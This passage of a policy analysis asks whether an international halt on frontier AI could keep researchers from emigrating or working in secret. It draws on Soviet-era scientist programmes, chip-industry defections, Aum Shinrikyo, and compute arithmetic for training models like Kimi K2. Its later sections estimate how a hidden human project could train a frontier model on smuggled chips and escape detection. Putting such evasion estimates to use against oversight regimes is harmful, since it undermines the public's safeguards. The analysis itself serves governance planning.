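To measure the danger directly, Ball and Gerber surveyed 602 physicists, biologists and chemists at twenty Russian institutes in 2002 and 2003 for *Russian Scientists and Rogue States* (2005). The ministry in charge of nuclear weapons would not let them into its institutes, so the sample leaves out most of the people who designed bombs.

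About 21% of respondents said they would consider working in Iran, Iraq, Syria or North Korea. The figure was 12% among those who had received a Western grant and 25% among those who had not. Half of the sample had received such a grant, which would make the overall figure 18.5%, so at least one of the three percentages must be approximate. Scientists with experience of weapons research were no more or less willing than the rest. Most respondents approved of limits on the right of weapons researchers to work abroad, which suggests that specialists may accept some controls on their own profession.

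Ball concluded that "the programs work". But people who win foreign grants probably have more Western colleagues and better English than people who don't, and so better alternatives to working in Iran. The most useful comparison would be with the 12% of the sample, about 72 people, who had applied for a Western grant and been turned down, but Ball's lecture groups them with those who never applied. The conference paper *Will Russian Scientists Go Rogue?* found that Russian grants did not make scientists less willing to consider such jobs, so the difference is not just that good scientists win grants. Scientists with ties to the West may still be more likely both to win Western grants and to dislike the idea of working in North Korea.

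The answers also poorly predict how many would go, since someone who would consider a job might not accept it. If 21% of the 21,000 people on the ISTC's books in 1998 had been ready to move, about 4,400 scientists would have been, and only a tiny fraction of that number are known to have gone. Some respondents may have hidden their real views, though, particularly grant holders who hoped for more Western money. The US State Department's ISTC programme paid for the survey, and Ball worked at an American weapons laboratory.

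### What $500 could do

A private programme provides a better test of whether grants change behaviour. In December 1992 the financier George Soros promised $100 million for scientists in the former Soviet Union. His foundation began with emergency grants of $500, about a year's salary for many of the scientists. It wanted to pay quickly, so it used a simple rule. Applicants received the money if they had published at least three papers in approved journals since 1988 and met a few other conditions, such as having a low income.

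In *Saving Soviet Science*, Ganguli (2011) used that rule to estimate the effect of the money. She compared scientists who just qualified, because the earliest of their three papers came out in 1988, with scientists who just missed the cutoff, because one of their three came out in 1987. The two groups had similar ages, fields and publication records, so the main difference was that only one was eligible.

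| | Just missed the cutoff (386 people) | Just met it (543 people) |
|---|---|---|
| Received a grant | 11% | 26% |
| Average papers published, 1994–1997 | 1.65 | 1.97 |
| Still publishing in 1998–2002 | 49.5% | 55.4% |
| Moved abroad, among those still publishing after 1993 | 10.0% | 9.3% |

The differences look small because many eligible scientists never applied, and because imperfect records make some people who missed the cutoff appear to have received grants. Meeting the cutoff raised the chance of getting a grant by about 15 percentage points and the chance of still publishing by about 6 points. If the grant caused all of that 6-point difference, it raised a recipient's chance of staying in science by 6/15, or about 40 points. Ganguli's full estimate, which also uses scientists further from the cutoff, is 41 points, with a standard error of 17, so the true effect could be much smaller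 or larger. The grant also more than doubled the number of papers recipients published. Ganguli (2017), the final version of the study, confirms both effects.

To explain how only $500 could still matter five years later, Ganguli suggests that the money helped people through the worst of the crisis, kept them in touch with other researchers, and perhaps gave them hope of further grants.

Outside Moscow, the grant raised the chance of staying in science during the first few years by 38 percentage points. She found no such gain in Moscow, where scientists could find better-paid jobs in business and had more chance of other grants. Most frontier AI researchers would be more like the Moscow scientists, with savings and plenty of other employers, so a modest grant would probably have little influence on them.

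The grant's effect on emigration is much less clear. Ganguli found no significant change overall. She estimates that the grant cut emigration from Moscow by 32 percentage points, but this is hard to believe because only about one in ten scientists near the cutoff emigrated.

A separate grant may have helped people leave. The foundation gave $1,000 to the teams of about 2,000 top scientists, and the team leaders became 5.7 percentage points more likely to emigrate than similar scientists without the award. Ganguli thinks the grant kept them productive enough to attract foreign offers. A regime that paid AI researchers to do impressive, publishable work at home could also make them more likely to leave.

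### The bill for AI researchers

In its post on outside states, MIRI does not specify how much former AI developers would earn in its proposed placements in safer research, who would pay them or for how long. Scher and colleagues cite Project Overcast, the American programme that recruited German rocket engineers after the Second World War, as a precedent for controlling researchers "by simply paying them well".

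The table below shows what salaries would cost each year for the 5,000 technical staff at top AI companies, and for a core of 150. It leaves out offices, support staff and compute.

| Pay per person | 5,000 people | 150 people |
|---|---|---|
| $100,000 | $500 million | $15 million |
| $300,000 | $1.5 billion | $45 million |
| $1 million | $5 billion | $150 million |
| $10 million | $50 billion | $1.5 billion |
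| $62.5 million | $312.5 billion | $9.4 billion |

Paying everyone $300,000 for one year would cost more than the $1.2 billion (not adjusted for inflation) that the ISTC committed to all its projects between 1994 and 2017. Soviet scientists were cheap to help because they had become so poor. Still, a coalition that included the United States and China could afford $5 billion a year if it believed ASI threatened human survival.

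The last row comes from the competition for talent in the summer of 2025. Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, said in June that Meta had offered some of his staff signing bonuses of $100 million. A Meta executive replied that only a very small number of senior people could expect such offers. The next month, The New York Times reported that Matt Deitke, a 24-year-old researcher, had turned down Meta's offer of about $125 million over four years and then accepted about $250 million over the same period, or about $62.5 million a year.

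A regime wouldn't have to match that. Companies make such offers because they expect to profit from frontier AI, and under a halt no legal employer in a participating state could use those skills in the same way. Competing offers would come from outside states or private projects. Having to move and the risk of punishment would also discourage researchers from accepting, so a placement could pay less than a foreign offer and still keep most of them.

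But the outside bidder would have one big advantage, because it needs to pay only the people it wants. If it offered ten researchers $20 million a year each, it would spend $200 million a year. If the regime didn't know which ten, it would have to spend $3 billion a year to match the offer for everyone in a core of 150.

Most of the money for the larger group would also go to people who would have stayed anyway. If 500 of the 5,000 would otherwise have gone abroad, and placements at $300,000 a year kept half of them from leaving, the regime would spend $6 million a year for each departure it prevented. That might be worth it for someone who could lead a frontier project, but probably not for most of the others.

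### Does money replace the work?

The ISTC paid scientists to do research, and the research may have mattered to them as much as the money. Ganguli cites evidence from the economist Scott Stern that some researchers have a "taste" for science and will accept lower pay to do it. Civilian work could satisfy that taste for Soviet physicists. A bomb designer who moved to reactor safety was still doing physics, because the physicists had lost their funding but nobody had banned their subject.

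AI placements could offer something similar to people who mainly enjoy hard technical problems. They might study how existing models work or build systems for medicine, and the MIRI draft would let them train moderately large models under supervision. Access to chips may therefore keep more of them than a higher salary would. Someone who wants to build the world's most capable AI would be much harder to satisfy, since no placement could legally offer that.

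Pay can't do much to stop people who act from conviction either. The National Academies warned that "one or two 'Klaus Fuchs's'" could do damage even if few Soviet scientists emigrated. Fuchs, a physicist on the wartime atomic bomb project, gave its secrets to the Soviet Union because he was a communist, even though he had a good job throughout. An AI researcher who thinks a halt is a terrible mistake might behave similarly.

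Good placements would also keep researchers in practice. If Belrose is right that safety and capabilities research are almost inseparable, thousands of former frontier researchers would spend the halt keeping up many of the skills it was meant to restrict.

### Would payments reward threats to leave?

If officials gave the best jobs to whoever seemed most likely to emigrate, researchers would have a reason to seek foreign offers, and some might then accept one. People might also enter the field if they expected the government to buy them out later.

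The Soviet programmes mostly avoided this by basing eligibility on past work. In the mid-1990s, the United States required 60% of the staff on the ISTC projects it funded to have weapons-related experience. Soros's grants depended on a publication record that most applicants had built before they heard of the grants. An AI regime could similarly limit placements to people who had done frontier work before a cutoff date earlier than the scheme's announcement, and pay everyone on the same scale. It could also hold back part of the salary. If it withheld $100,000 a year for ten years and paid the total only to those who stayed, a researcher who left near the end would lose almost $1 million.

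A fixed pay scale would prevent officials from responding when one important researcher received a genuine offer from abroad. It would also be unpopular. In the 1990s, some Americans asked why their government was supporting Russian scientists while laboratories at home were laying people off. Voters might be angrier about paying $300,000 a year to people who had already got rich by building the technology their governments now considered too dangerous.

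The payments would have to last as long as the halt, perhaps decades, and the ISTC's founders knew that one or two years of support would not permanently change a career. The ISTC also depended on Russia's consent as its host. Russia eventually left, and the centre moved from Moscow to Kazakhstan in 2015. A state that left an AI regime in the same way would still have the researchers whom the coalition had helped it keep.

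## Would some researchers go to private projects instead?

A researcher who turned down a government placement could join a company in a country that allows her work, a company at home that stays just inside the law, or a hidden private project. People in other fields have done each of these, though rarely because of controls on them as individuals.

### Companies that shop for rules

Scientists can already edit the genes of a human embryo, but many countries forbid anyone to start a pregnancy with an edited embryo. In the United States, the ban is a passage of about 100 words that Congress attaches to its spending bills every year, according to Undark (2026). It stops the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) from considering any clinical study that involves edited embryos. Bloomberg reports, in an article reprinted by Jewish World Review, that companies may still edit embryos in the laboratory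 with private money. A start-up can therefore do most of its research in the United States and go abroad only to start a pregnancy.

At least two start-ups have looked for a place that allows embryo editing. One of them, Preventive, is a San Francisco company that has raised $30 million from backers including Sam Altman of OpenAI and his husband, according to The Independent. Glazer, Long and Marcus (2025) reported its search in *Genetically Engineered Babies Are Banned*, and Long named the United Arab Emirates as a possibility in KQED's *Bay Area Startups Want to Make Genetically Engineered Babies* (2025). Executives had said privately that a couple was interested in taking part. The company's founder called this inaccurate and said there would be no baby until research had shown the method to be safe.

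Bootstrap Bio, also in California, planned to start human trials in Honduras in 2026 or 2027 but closed in late 2025. Manhattan Genomics of New York closed at around the same time. An article republished by the Center for Genetics and Society attributes both closures to money problems and internal conflict. Manhattan's successor, Origin Genomics, promised in March 2026 to operate only in the United States. Its founder told NPR (*This startup wants to prove gene-editing embryos is safe*, 2026) that she hopes to collect enough data to persuade Congress to lift the ban. No public report shows any of the four companies moving its research abroad.

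John Zhang, a New York fertility doctor, went abroad to use a treatment that combines the DNA of three people, which American regulators do not permit. His team transferred the embryo to the mother in Mexico, where, he said, there were no rules, and in 2016 he announced the birth of a boy. The FDA warned him the next year to stop marketing the technique. Clinics in several loosely regulated countries now offer it to foreign patients.

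Gene therapy companies have similarly turned to Próspera, a privately run zone on the Honduran island of Roatán that writes many of its own regulations. Minicircle, a small American start-up, sponsored a trial on the island to test an injection that makes the body produce more of the protein follistatin. MedPath lists the trial as completed, with a recruitment target of 43 people. Medical tourists were travelling there for the injection by 2023, according to Bloomberg Law's *Medical Tourists Go to Honduras for a Supposed Fountain of Youth* (2023). CenterWatch's *Safety and Efficacy of Klotho and Follistatin Gene Therapy* describes another trial in which participants could be tested in the United States but had to receive the therapy at a site "not under FDA jurisdiction".

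Honduras repealed the law behind such zones in 2022, and its Supreme Court ruled them unconstitutional in 2024. Próspera kept operating, and its American parent company is claiming nearly $11 billion from Honduras in international arbitration. A small state that let AI companies in and later wanted to join a regime could face a similar claim.

In the cases that went ahead, the permissive country hosted a procedure that took a few hours, while the company's staff and investors could stay where they were. An AI company would find this harder under the MIRI draft. If a participating state applied the do-not-assist duty to everyone under its jurisdiction, employees who helped from inside that state would be breaking the law, so the company would have to move them.

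Limited access to customers may also hold back a company that moves abroad. Pharmaceutical Technology reports doubts that the FDA would accept data from Próspera for approving a therapy, so a company there may end up serving only patients who can fly in. An AI company can reach customers over the internet, but participating states could make it illegal to buy from one that does banned research. That would hurt a business more than a project that a rich government or a billionaire funded out of conviction.

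### Companies just inside the law

Most AI researchers who leave a big lab to start a company start it in the country where they already work. Investors have been quick to fund the best-known researchers, as these examples from 2024 to 2026 show.

| Company | Where founders came from | Money raised | Stated aim |
|---|---|---|---|
| Safe Superintelligence | OpenAI and elsewhere | $1 billion in September 2024, and reportedly $2 billion more in 2025 | Build safe superintelligence, free of short-term commercial pressure |
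| Thinking Machines Lab | OpenAI | About $2 billion in July 2025 | Make AI easier to understand and customise |
| Periodic Labs | OpenAI and Google DeepMind | $300 million in September 2025 | Use AI and robotic laboratories to discover new materials |
| Reflection AI | Google DeepMind | $2 billion in October 2025 | Build frontier models that anyone can download |
| AMI Labs | Meta | About $1 billion in March 2026 | Build AI that learns how the physical world works |

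Safe Superintelligence had about ten employees and nothing to sell when it raised its first $1 billion, or about $100 million per employee. No controls on researchers existed at the time, so these founders had other reasons to leave. Their stated aims suggest they wanted to choose their own direction, which fits what other researchers have said about why they move. The list includes only famous people who succeeded. An ordinary engineer at the same labs could not expect such offers, and founders who fail to raise money rarely make the news.

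Under a halt, investors would have much less reason to pay these sums, because they were mostly betting on frontier AI. Safe Superintelligence and Reflection AI could not lawfully pursue their present aims under the MIRI draft. Periodic Labs might be able to, since the draft explicitly encourages AI research in materials science. The company's $300 million would pay 1,000 people $300,000 each for a year. If private investors kept funding such work, a regime would need fewer government placements.

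Joining such a company would not count as flight, and if the researcher would otherwise have gone abroad, it is probably the best realistic outcome for a regime.

But a company that works close to the boundary has a commercial reason to cross it. At AMI Labs, for example, founder Yann LeCun has long argued that large language models will not reach human-level intelligence and that a different approach is needed. The draft lets officials restrict other approaches to AI if they seem likely to lead to ASI. A founder in LeCun's position would therefore want investors, but not regulators, to believe that the new approach could lead to ASI. The draft allows for auditors inside the company, who might be able to tell whether the approach could do so, but only if they understood the research about as well as the founders do.

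Start-ups also struggle to keep staff. Daniel Gross, a co-founder of Safe Superintelligence, left for Meta in 2025, and two co-founders of Thinking Machines Lab returned to OpenAI in January 2026. Under a halt, the big labs could not recruit for frontier work, but an outside state or a private project might, and a start-up full of former frontier researchers would be an obvious place to look.

### Aum Shinrikyo

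Aum Shinrikyo, a Japanese religious sect that expected the end of the world, is the best-documented case of a private group using trained scientists in a secret weapons programme. On 20 March 1995 its members released the nerve agent sarin on the Tokyo underground. The attack killed thirteen people and injured more than 5,500, according to Zanders's *Assessing the Risk of Chemical and Biological Weapons Proliferation to Terrorists*.

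Danzig, Sageman and colleagues (2011) reconstructed the sect's weapons programme in *Aum Shinrikyo*, a report for the Center for a New American Security (CNAS), a Washington think tank. They interviewed key members, including some on death row (NTI, *Revisiting Aum Shinrikyo*). The sect had thousands of followers but gave the weapons work to a small inner circle. Seiichi Endo, who led the biological side, had been a graduate student in virology at Kyoto University. Masami Tsuchiya, the main chemist, had a master's degree in organic chemistry. A physicist who had worked in the steel industry oversaw much of the technical work, and a doctor assisted. They had joined a religion, and its leader, Shoko Asahara, later drew them into making weapons.

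The sect's biological programme began in 1990 and failed. Members tried several times to spread disease or toxins around Tokyo, but nobody is known to have died. The sect's chemists were more successful, making sarin that killed eight people in Matsumoto in June 1994 and was then used to attack Tokyo. But the factory they built to produce the nerve agent in bulk never worked as planned.

Danzig's explanation for the difference is that biology depended more on tacit knowledge, which people gain from experience and documents do not fully convey. At the study's launch, reported in CNAS's *Cult Demonstrates Chemical Terrorism Threat* (2011), he said that growing bacteria takes a "hands-on feel", whereas a trained chemist can follow a recipe. The sect's strict hierarchy made it easy to start and fund a programme, because one man could order it, but Danzig and colleagues found that the hierarchy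 also distorted how members developed the weapons and judged their own progress.

A hidden AI project that recruited people from frontier labs would have the hands-on experience that Endo lacked. But its goal would be much harder than Tsuchiya's. He was making something that governments had first made more than fifty years earlier, while a project aiming at ASI would have to do what no lab had done, with far less compute than the labs had used.

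Worryingly, the sect also worked on these weapons for about five years, making many mistakes, before the police raided its main sites two days after the Tokyo attack. Police had begun to suspect it some months earlier. But its members had unusual reasons to keep quiet, since they revered Asahara and knew the sect had murdered people who tried to leave or opposed it. AI researchers who joined a secret project for money or out of curiosity would probably be less loyal.

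### How large a secret project could be

Scher and colleagues expect a determined intelligence service to notice a large secret effort with many researchers and AI chips. But they admit that smaller efforts, such as work on a different approach to AI, "might only involve a few researchers and commonly available hardware". They give this as a reason to protect whistleblowers.

Large projects are much harder to keep secret than small ones. If each member of a secret project has a 2% chance each year of reporting it or giving it away, and these chances are independent, the chance that none of n members does so over t years is 0.98ⁿᵗ.

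| People in the project | Still secret after one year | Still secret after five years |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 90% | 60% |
| 10 | 82% | 36% |
| 100 | 13% | Less than 0.01% |

The 2% is invented, and people in a close group don't decide independently. A team of ten who all share the same convictions could stay secret for much longer than the table shows. But if one of them changes her mind, others may follow.

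People outside a project who learn of it may also stay silent. In 2018 the Chinese scientist He Jiankui announced that he and a small team in China had created the first gene-edited babies. A court later sentenced him to three years in prison. Several American scientists had known or strongly suspected what he was planning. Some urged him not to go ahead, but none alerted the public or stopped him. They had no clear authority to report to and no duty to report. The MIRI draft would provide an authority but not a duty. An algorithm on a few computers would also be easier to hide than the births, especially as He wanted credit for them.

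### Would closing the border push work underground?

If a government barred researchers from frontier AI and then stopped them from leaving, most of those who would have emigrated would presumably take permitted work instead. Some might continue their frontier research in secret, and officials would find it harder to monitor them than if they had moved to a known lab abroad.

Whether that would make exit limits self-defeating depends on how many people hide and how dangerous they are. Let A be the average danger from a researcher who gets abroad, H the danger from one who works in secret at home, and h the share of those kept at home who turn to secret work. Ignoring any danger from the rest, exit limits reduce the total danger if

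h × H < A

Suppose exit limits stop 90 researchers from leaving, and one in twenty of them keeps working in secret. There would then be four or five researchers in hiding instead of 90 abroad. If each were as dangerous as a researcher abroad, the limits would greatly reduce the danger. If each were ten times as dangerous, because nobody could see the work in time to stop it, the limits would still reduce the danger, but they would increase it if more than one in ten hid.

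A researcher in hiding would usually get less done. She could not advertise for colleagues, and under the MIRI draft she could not lawfully assemble a large cluster of chips. The police could search her home, but they could do little about a lab in an outside state. So H is probably lower than A for the typical researcher, although it could be higher for the rare researcher who can make an important discovery with only a few computers.

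Nobody has measured h in any field. The nearest evidence comes from Soviet scientists who lost their jobs after applying to emigrate and then waited years for permission. Many of them kept working. From 1972, a group of Jewish physicists and mathematicians held a regular seminar in Moscow apartments, which foreign scientists sometimes attended. Alexander Lerner, the control specialist who waited until 1988, also held a seminar at his home. The authorities harassed the participants for years. In 1980 they arrested Viktor Brailovsky, the computer scientist then running the main seminar, and later sent him into internal exile.

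These scientists show that people who lose their jobs and cannot leave may still carry on with research that needs little equipment. But they had not lost the right to study physics, and they met more or less openly because they wanted the world to know about them. Someone whose research was a crime would take a greater risk and have less to gain from publicity. Their example therefore suggests that h would be above zero, but not by how much.

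China's exit approvals are weak evidence on whether researchers would go to private projects, because the researchers on its list can still do frontier work legally. East Germany's closed border has the same limitation, since the engineers it kept in mostly had lawful jobs in their own fields. A country that banned a type of research and also stopped the researchers from leaving would be better evidence, but no modern state seems to have done this to a whole profession.

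Exit limits are more likely to lead to remote work than to a secret laboratory. A researcher who could not leave might advise a project in a country outside the rules from home, while the project supplied the chips and other staff. The police could still reach her, but an airport passport check would not stop her. A government that imposed exit limits would therefore also need more interviews and auditors at home, because some of the people most determined to continue would be kept in the country.

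## What could those who leave build?

A researcher who goes abroad or into hiding takes her know-how but leaves behind her lab's chips and most of her colleagues. The harm she could do depends on the people, compute and time available to her new project, and a severe shortage of any one can make the other two nearly useless. The chip industry offers good examples, because some of its engineers took tacit knowledge to a rival and we can see what they made with it.

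### Liang Mong-song

Chipmaking depends heavily on tacit knowledge, because engineers have to tune hundreds of production steps by trial and error. Until 2009 Liang Mong-song was a senior research director at TSMC, the Taiwanese company that makes most of the world's advanced chips. He later joined Samsung, its South Korean rival, and TSMC took him to court. Outside experts compared the two companies' processes, and the court found that he had revealed secrets that let Samsung copy TSMC's process for making FinFETs, transistors that stick up from the chip like fins, according to a report relayed by 9to5Mac's *Trade secrets stolen from TSMC helped Samsung win Apple’s A9 chip business*. By 2015 both companies were making processors for the same iPhone models.

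That August, Taiwan's Supreme Court barred Liang from working for Samsung until the end of the year and from disclosing TSMC's secrets, according to TIPLO's *TSCM Wins Case Against Former Exec for Leaking Trade Secrets to Samsung* (2015). The ban on working for Samsung came six years after he had left TSMC and lasted about four months.

In 2017 Liang moved to SMIC, China's largest chipmaker, and took about 200 engineers with him, according to Wccftech's *SMIC & Chinese Pursuit of Latest 5nm Chip Process Will Be Gutted*. In a resignation letter in December 2020, he wrote that SMIC had gone from developing 28-nanometre chips to 7-nanometre ones during his time there (smaller numbers mean newer generations of the technology). He was angry that the board had appointed a vice-chairman without consulting him, so he had reason to stress his own contribution. Investors seem to have thought he mattered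 too, since SMIC's shares fell almost 10% after reports of his resignation, according to Bloomberg's *Shares of China’s chief chipmaker plunge after co-CEO departs without warning* (2020). He later withdrew the letter and stayed as joint chief executive, Verdict reported.

Liang's experience could not make up for missing machines. SMIC was waiting for extreme ultraviolet (EUV) lithography machines, which print the finest circuits, before it could develop 5-nanometre chips. Caixin Global's *Clash of Two Tech Whizzes Reflects Leading Chipmaker SMIC at Crossroads* (2020) quoted analysts who thought SMIC would almost certainly have to fall back on older technologies. They were partly wrong, since SMIC went on to make a 7-nanometre processor without EUV machines. The analysis firm TechInsights found it in a Huawei phone in 2023. By then TSMC was producing chips two generations newer.

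Both of Liang's new employers already had factories, trained staff and a lot of money. An AI researcher in a similar position would be most useful to a lab that had plenty of chips and was a little behind the leaders.

### The engineers from ASML

ASML, a Dutch company, is the only firm that sells EUV machines, and it has never sold one to a customer in China. Reuters' *Inside China’s ‘Manhattan Project’ to rival Western chip power* (2025) describes a prototype that a team of former ASML engineers completed in Shenzhen in early 2025. It produced EUV light but had not yet made a working chip. The Chinese government's target for working chips is 2028, but people close to the project think 2030 is more realistic.

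The anonymous sources said copying the machine would have been nearly impossible without the ASML veterans. Many were Chinese-born engineers who had recently retired, so they had the knowledge but less to lose professionally. In its wider drive to recruit chip experts from abroad, China offered signing bonuses of $420,000 to $700,000 and help with buying a home. Some recruits worked under false names.

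But the veterans also had a lot of help:

- Huawei coordinated companies and research institutes with thousands of engineers.
- About 100 recent graduates took apart and rebuilt components from existing machines, with a camera filming each desk.
- Buyers obtained parts from old ASML machines and second-hand markets, sometimes through intermediaries that hid the final customer.
- A state institute worked out how to combine the EUV light with the machine's optics.

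The project still struggled to match the mirrors that the German company Zeiss makes for ASML. Reuters reported in 2026 that the prototype was still years from production.

Even so, copying seems much faster than inventing. ASML built its first prototype in 2001, but its customers did not sell chips made with the technology until 2019, 18 years later. If China's engineers produce working chips in 2030, they will have taken about five years from their own prototype, though a working chip is an easier goal than a commercial one. Former frontier researchers could save an outside project years of failed experiments. They would save much less time on anything no lab had yet done, including ASI.

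The case also shows that people who have already left are hard to control. ASML told Reuters that it can't restrict where former employees work. It won an $845 million judgment in 2019 against a former engineer accused of stealing trade secrets, but he filed for bankruptcy and still operates in Beijing with government support. China reportedly gave some recruits passports and let them keep their foreign citizenship, although its law forbids dual nationality.

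### Yang Zhilin and Moonshot AI

Yang Zhilin is one of the ten researchers in Sheehan and Zhuang's sample who went from the United States to China. He earned his undergraduate degree at Tsinghua University and a doctorate at Carnegie Mellon, where he was lead author on widely cited papers. In 2023 he founded Moonshot AI in China.

About two years later Moonshot released Kimi K2, a language model that anyone can download. The company's paper, *Kimi K2* (2025), reports that on 17 July 2025 the model ranked first among open models and fifth overall on a public leaderboard where users vote for the better answer. Two years is a short time for a new company to get that close to the frontier, though better models have come out since.

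No controls had pushed Yang out, but his case is useful because we know some of what his company had. It raised more than $1 billion and could hire from China's large pool of AI graduates. It trained Kimi K2 on Nvidia H800s, versions of the H100 with slower links between chips, which Nvidia designed to satisfy American export rules. The model's architecture is similar to that of DeepSeek-V3, which another Chinese company had published, and its training method extends Muon, a published technique. Under the MIRI draft, a founder in Yang's position would find it harder to get the chips and could not expect others to keep publishing their methods.

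### How large a team?

The February 2026 version of *Kimi K2* has 199 authors, up from the 168 that Scher and colleagues counted. DeepSeek-V3 also has 199. A group that size is about 4% of the estimated 5,000 technical staff at top AI companies, so a regime could keep 96% of them and still lose enough people to match the size of either team.

But 200 people who left for their own reasons might not have the skills Moonshot hired for. Training a large model takes specialists in data, chip networks, numerical stability and other areas, and one missing skill can hold up everyone else.

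Suppose a project needs ten specialities, each held by 50 of the 5,000 people. If 200 people left at random, they would have about a one in four chance of including at least one specialist in every area. With 500 people the chance would be about 95%, and with 50 it would be close to zero. These specialities are invented, and in reality people have more than one skill and can learn others.

Recruiters also don't choose at random. An outside state could pick ten leaders with the right mix of skills and have them train local engineers, much as China combined ASML veterans with new graduates. It might need far fewer than 200 emigrants, although training the local engineers would take time. Even a complete set of specialists would have to learn to work together, which the teams behind these two papers had already done.

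### How much compute?

We can estimate the compute used to train Kimi K2 from published figures. The model has about a trillion parameters, the numbers adjusted during training, which are divided into 384 groups called experts. Only eight of these, plus one shared expert, process any given token (a word or part of a word), so about 32 billion parameters are active at a time.

Training takes about six operations per active parameter per token. Two are for predicting the next token and four for working out how to improve the prediction. Moonshot used 15.5 trillion tokens, so the total is

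6 × 32 billion × 15.5 trillion ≈ 3 × 10²⁴ FLOP

This is about three times the MIRI draft's limit of 10²⁴ FLOP. A smaller collaboration between the American start-ups Arcee AI, Prime Intellect and DatologyAI also exceeded the limit. Their *Arcee Trinity Large Technical Report* (2026) describes a model with 13 billion active parameters trained on 17 trillion tokens, which works out to about 1.3 × 10²⁴ FLOP.

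The largest cluster that could stay unmonitored under the draft has 16 H100 chips. At 4 × 10¹⁴ useful operations per second each, they perform 6.4 × 10¹⁵ together. Kimi K2's training would take them

3 × 10²⁴ ÷ 6.4 × 10¹⁵ ≈ 470 million seconds, or about 15 years

Scher and colleagues assume that the chips use a faster, less precise number format, which would cut the training time to about six years. DeepSeek-V3's training suggests it would take longer. That model needed slightly more arithmetic than Kimi K2 and took 2.788 million chip-hours on H800s, which would be about 20 years on 16 chips.

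Even these estimates are generous, because Kimi K2 would not fit in the memory of 16 standard H100s. The model takes up about 2 terabytes at two bytes per parameter, and the chips have about 1.3 terabytes in total. Training also needs several times the model's size in extra memory for its working values. A hidden team would have to train a smaller model or keep moving data in and out of slower memory.

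The time falls quickly with more chips. The table assumes that chips lose no efficiency in larger clusters and that 16 chips cost about $500,000, the draft's 2025 figure. The last column shows a run 100 times as large as Kimi K2's, which is closer in size to the largest runs of 2025.

| H100 chips | Cost of the chips | Kimi K2's training | A run 100 times as large |
|---|---|---|---|
| 16 | $500,000 | 15 years | 1,500 years |
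| 100 | $3 million | 2.4 years | 240 years |
| 1,000 | $31 million | 87 days | 24 years |
| 10,000 | $310 million | 9 days | 2.4 years |
| 100,000 | $3.1 billion | 21 hours | 87 days |

The row for 1,000 chips is the most worrying for enforcement. Scher and colleagues think intelligence services could probably find a data centre with around 10,000 H100s, but say it is unclear whether those services could find one with 1,000. A private project with $31 million of smuggled chips could train something like Kimi K2 in three months and might escape notice.

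That would break the draft's rules but would not by itself bring ASI much closer, because anyone can already download Kimi K2. Former frontier researchers would do more harm if they improved such a model. The draft limits further training of existing models to 10²³ FLOP, which 16 H100s could perform in about six months. Memory would again be a problem, though a smaller one with techniques that adjust only a small part of a model.

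### If the algorithms keep improving

If algorithms became three times as efficient each year, as the draft assumes, they would be 27 times as efficient after three years. Training Kimi K2 on 16 chips would then take 15/27 of a year, or a little under seven months. The table shows how long the same run would take at this and other rates.

| Yearly improvement | Start after 1 year | Start after 3 years | Start after 5 years |
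|---|---|---|---|
| None | 15 years | 15 years | 15 years |
| 1.5 times | 10 years | 4.4 years | 2 years |
| 3 times | 5 years | 7 months | 23 days |
| 10 times | 18 months | 5 days | 1 hour |

At MIRI's higher estimate of 60 times a year, a one-year delay would cut the run to three months. The fastest cases are unreliable over several years, because the estimates come from a period when thousands of people were free to do the research and had more chips every year.

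If algorithms became three times as efficient each year, a team with 16 chips would finish soonest by waiting about two and a half years and then training for eleven months. That would take about three and a half years in total, compared with 15 if the team started training immediately. But someone has to improve the algorithms during the wait, and under an effective halt most of the people who used to do that would have stopped. Those who left might have to make much of the progress themselves.

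Their share of the old research effort therefore matters a great deal. The next table shows how long it would be before 16 chips could train Kimi K2 in one year. The middle column assumes that the speed of progress is proportional to effort. The last column assumes that it is proportional to the square root of effort, to allow for duplicated work in large groups.

| Share of today's research effort that continues | Progress proportional to effort | Progress proportional to its square root |
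|---|---|---|
| 100% | 2.5 years | 2.5 years |
| 10% | 25 years | 8 years |
| 4% | 62 years | 12 years |
| 1% | 250 years | 25 years |

On these assumptions, a team of 200, or 4% of the 5,000, would need 12 to 62 years. That range matters little for a five-year halt, but it could decide whether a halt of several decades succeeded. Nobody knows which column is closer to the truth, and the team's access to chips would also affect how long it took.

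*Kimi K2* describes both research that needs few chips and research that needs many. Moonshot compared small models, each trained with between 1.2 × 10²⁰ and 9 × 10²⁰ FLOP, to decide how many attention heads the final model should have, which affects how it relates the words in a text. Sixteen H100s could do the smallest of these runs in about five hours and the largest in a day and a half. Other small experiments showed that a model with more experts, but the same number active, could reach the same quality with up to 1.69 times less compute.

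The problem with Muon was harder to find in small models. When Moonshot tried it on a model with 9 billion active parameters, some internal values grew large enough to threaten to destabilise training. Moonshot found a way to limit these values, and the full run had no sudden failures. A team that could afford to test only on tiny models might have missed the problem and then lost months of work on its one large attempt.

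### Outside states with chips

The draft's 16-chip limit matters most for a secret project inside a participating state. An outside state could use every chip it had, so the number it held when the regime began would matter more than the limit.

The Gulf states are the obvious example. In November 2025 the US Commerce Department authorised the export of up to 35,000 of Nvidia's GB300 chips, or their equivalent, to each of two state-backed companies, G42 in the United Arab Emirates and Humain in Saudi Arabia. Authorisation does not guarantee delivery, and American companies will run some of the planned data centres. But even if each GB300 were no faster than an H100, 35,000 of them could train Kimi K2 in two and a half days.

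MIRI thinks it is vital that countries with very large numbers of AI chips join, and expects most to do so because they depend on trade with the United States, China or both. That seems right for the Gulf states, which would need American approval for each new generation of Nvidia hardware. AI chips also depend on a small number of suppliers. American firms design most of the chips, TSMC makes nearly all of them, ASML supplies the machines for making them, and three companies in South Korea and the United States dominate the market for the special memory the chips use.

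This gives the coalition strong control over future supplies but less over chips that a state already has. MIRI counts on chips wearing out to shrink outside stocks. But if 10% of the 35,000 failed each year, about 12,000 would still work after ten years, and they could perform Kimi K2's training in a week. If 30% failed each year, about 1,000 would remain, and the same training would take three months. These failure rates are guesses, but waiting for chips to fail would be a poor plan against a state that started with tens of thousands of them.

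Emigrants would probably make the most difference in a state with many chips but few people who could use them well. One hundred researchers would increase a local team of 200 by half. In a state with many experts but few chips, the newcomers would have to compete with local researchers for computing time.

### If the United States or China stayed out

Researchers who leave would matter much less if either of the two leading countries, the United States or China, refused to join. That country would already be able to train frontier models, and a hundred arrivals would add only 2% to a workforce of 5,000. The regime's main problem would be the country's own programme, which researcher controls elsewhere would do little to affect.

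If the United States stayed out of the coalition, it would offer by far the best jobs. Researchers from participating states could join well-equipped labs with colleagues they already knew. The coalition could try to withhold TSMC's production, ASML's machines and Korean memory, but these suppliers are in places that depend on the United States for security, so they might well refuse to cooperate.

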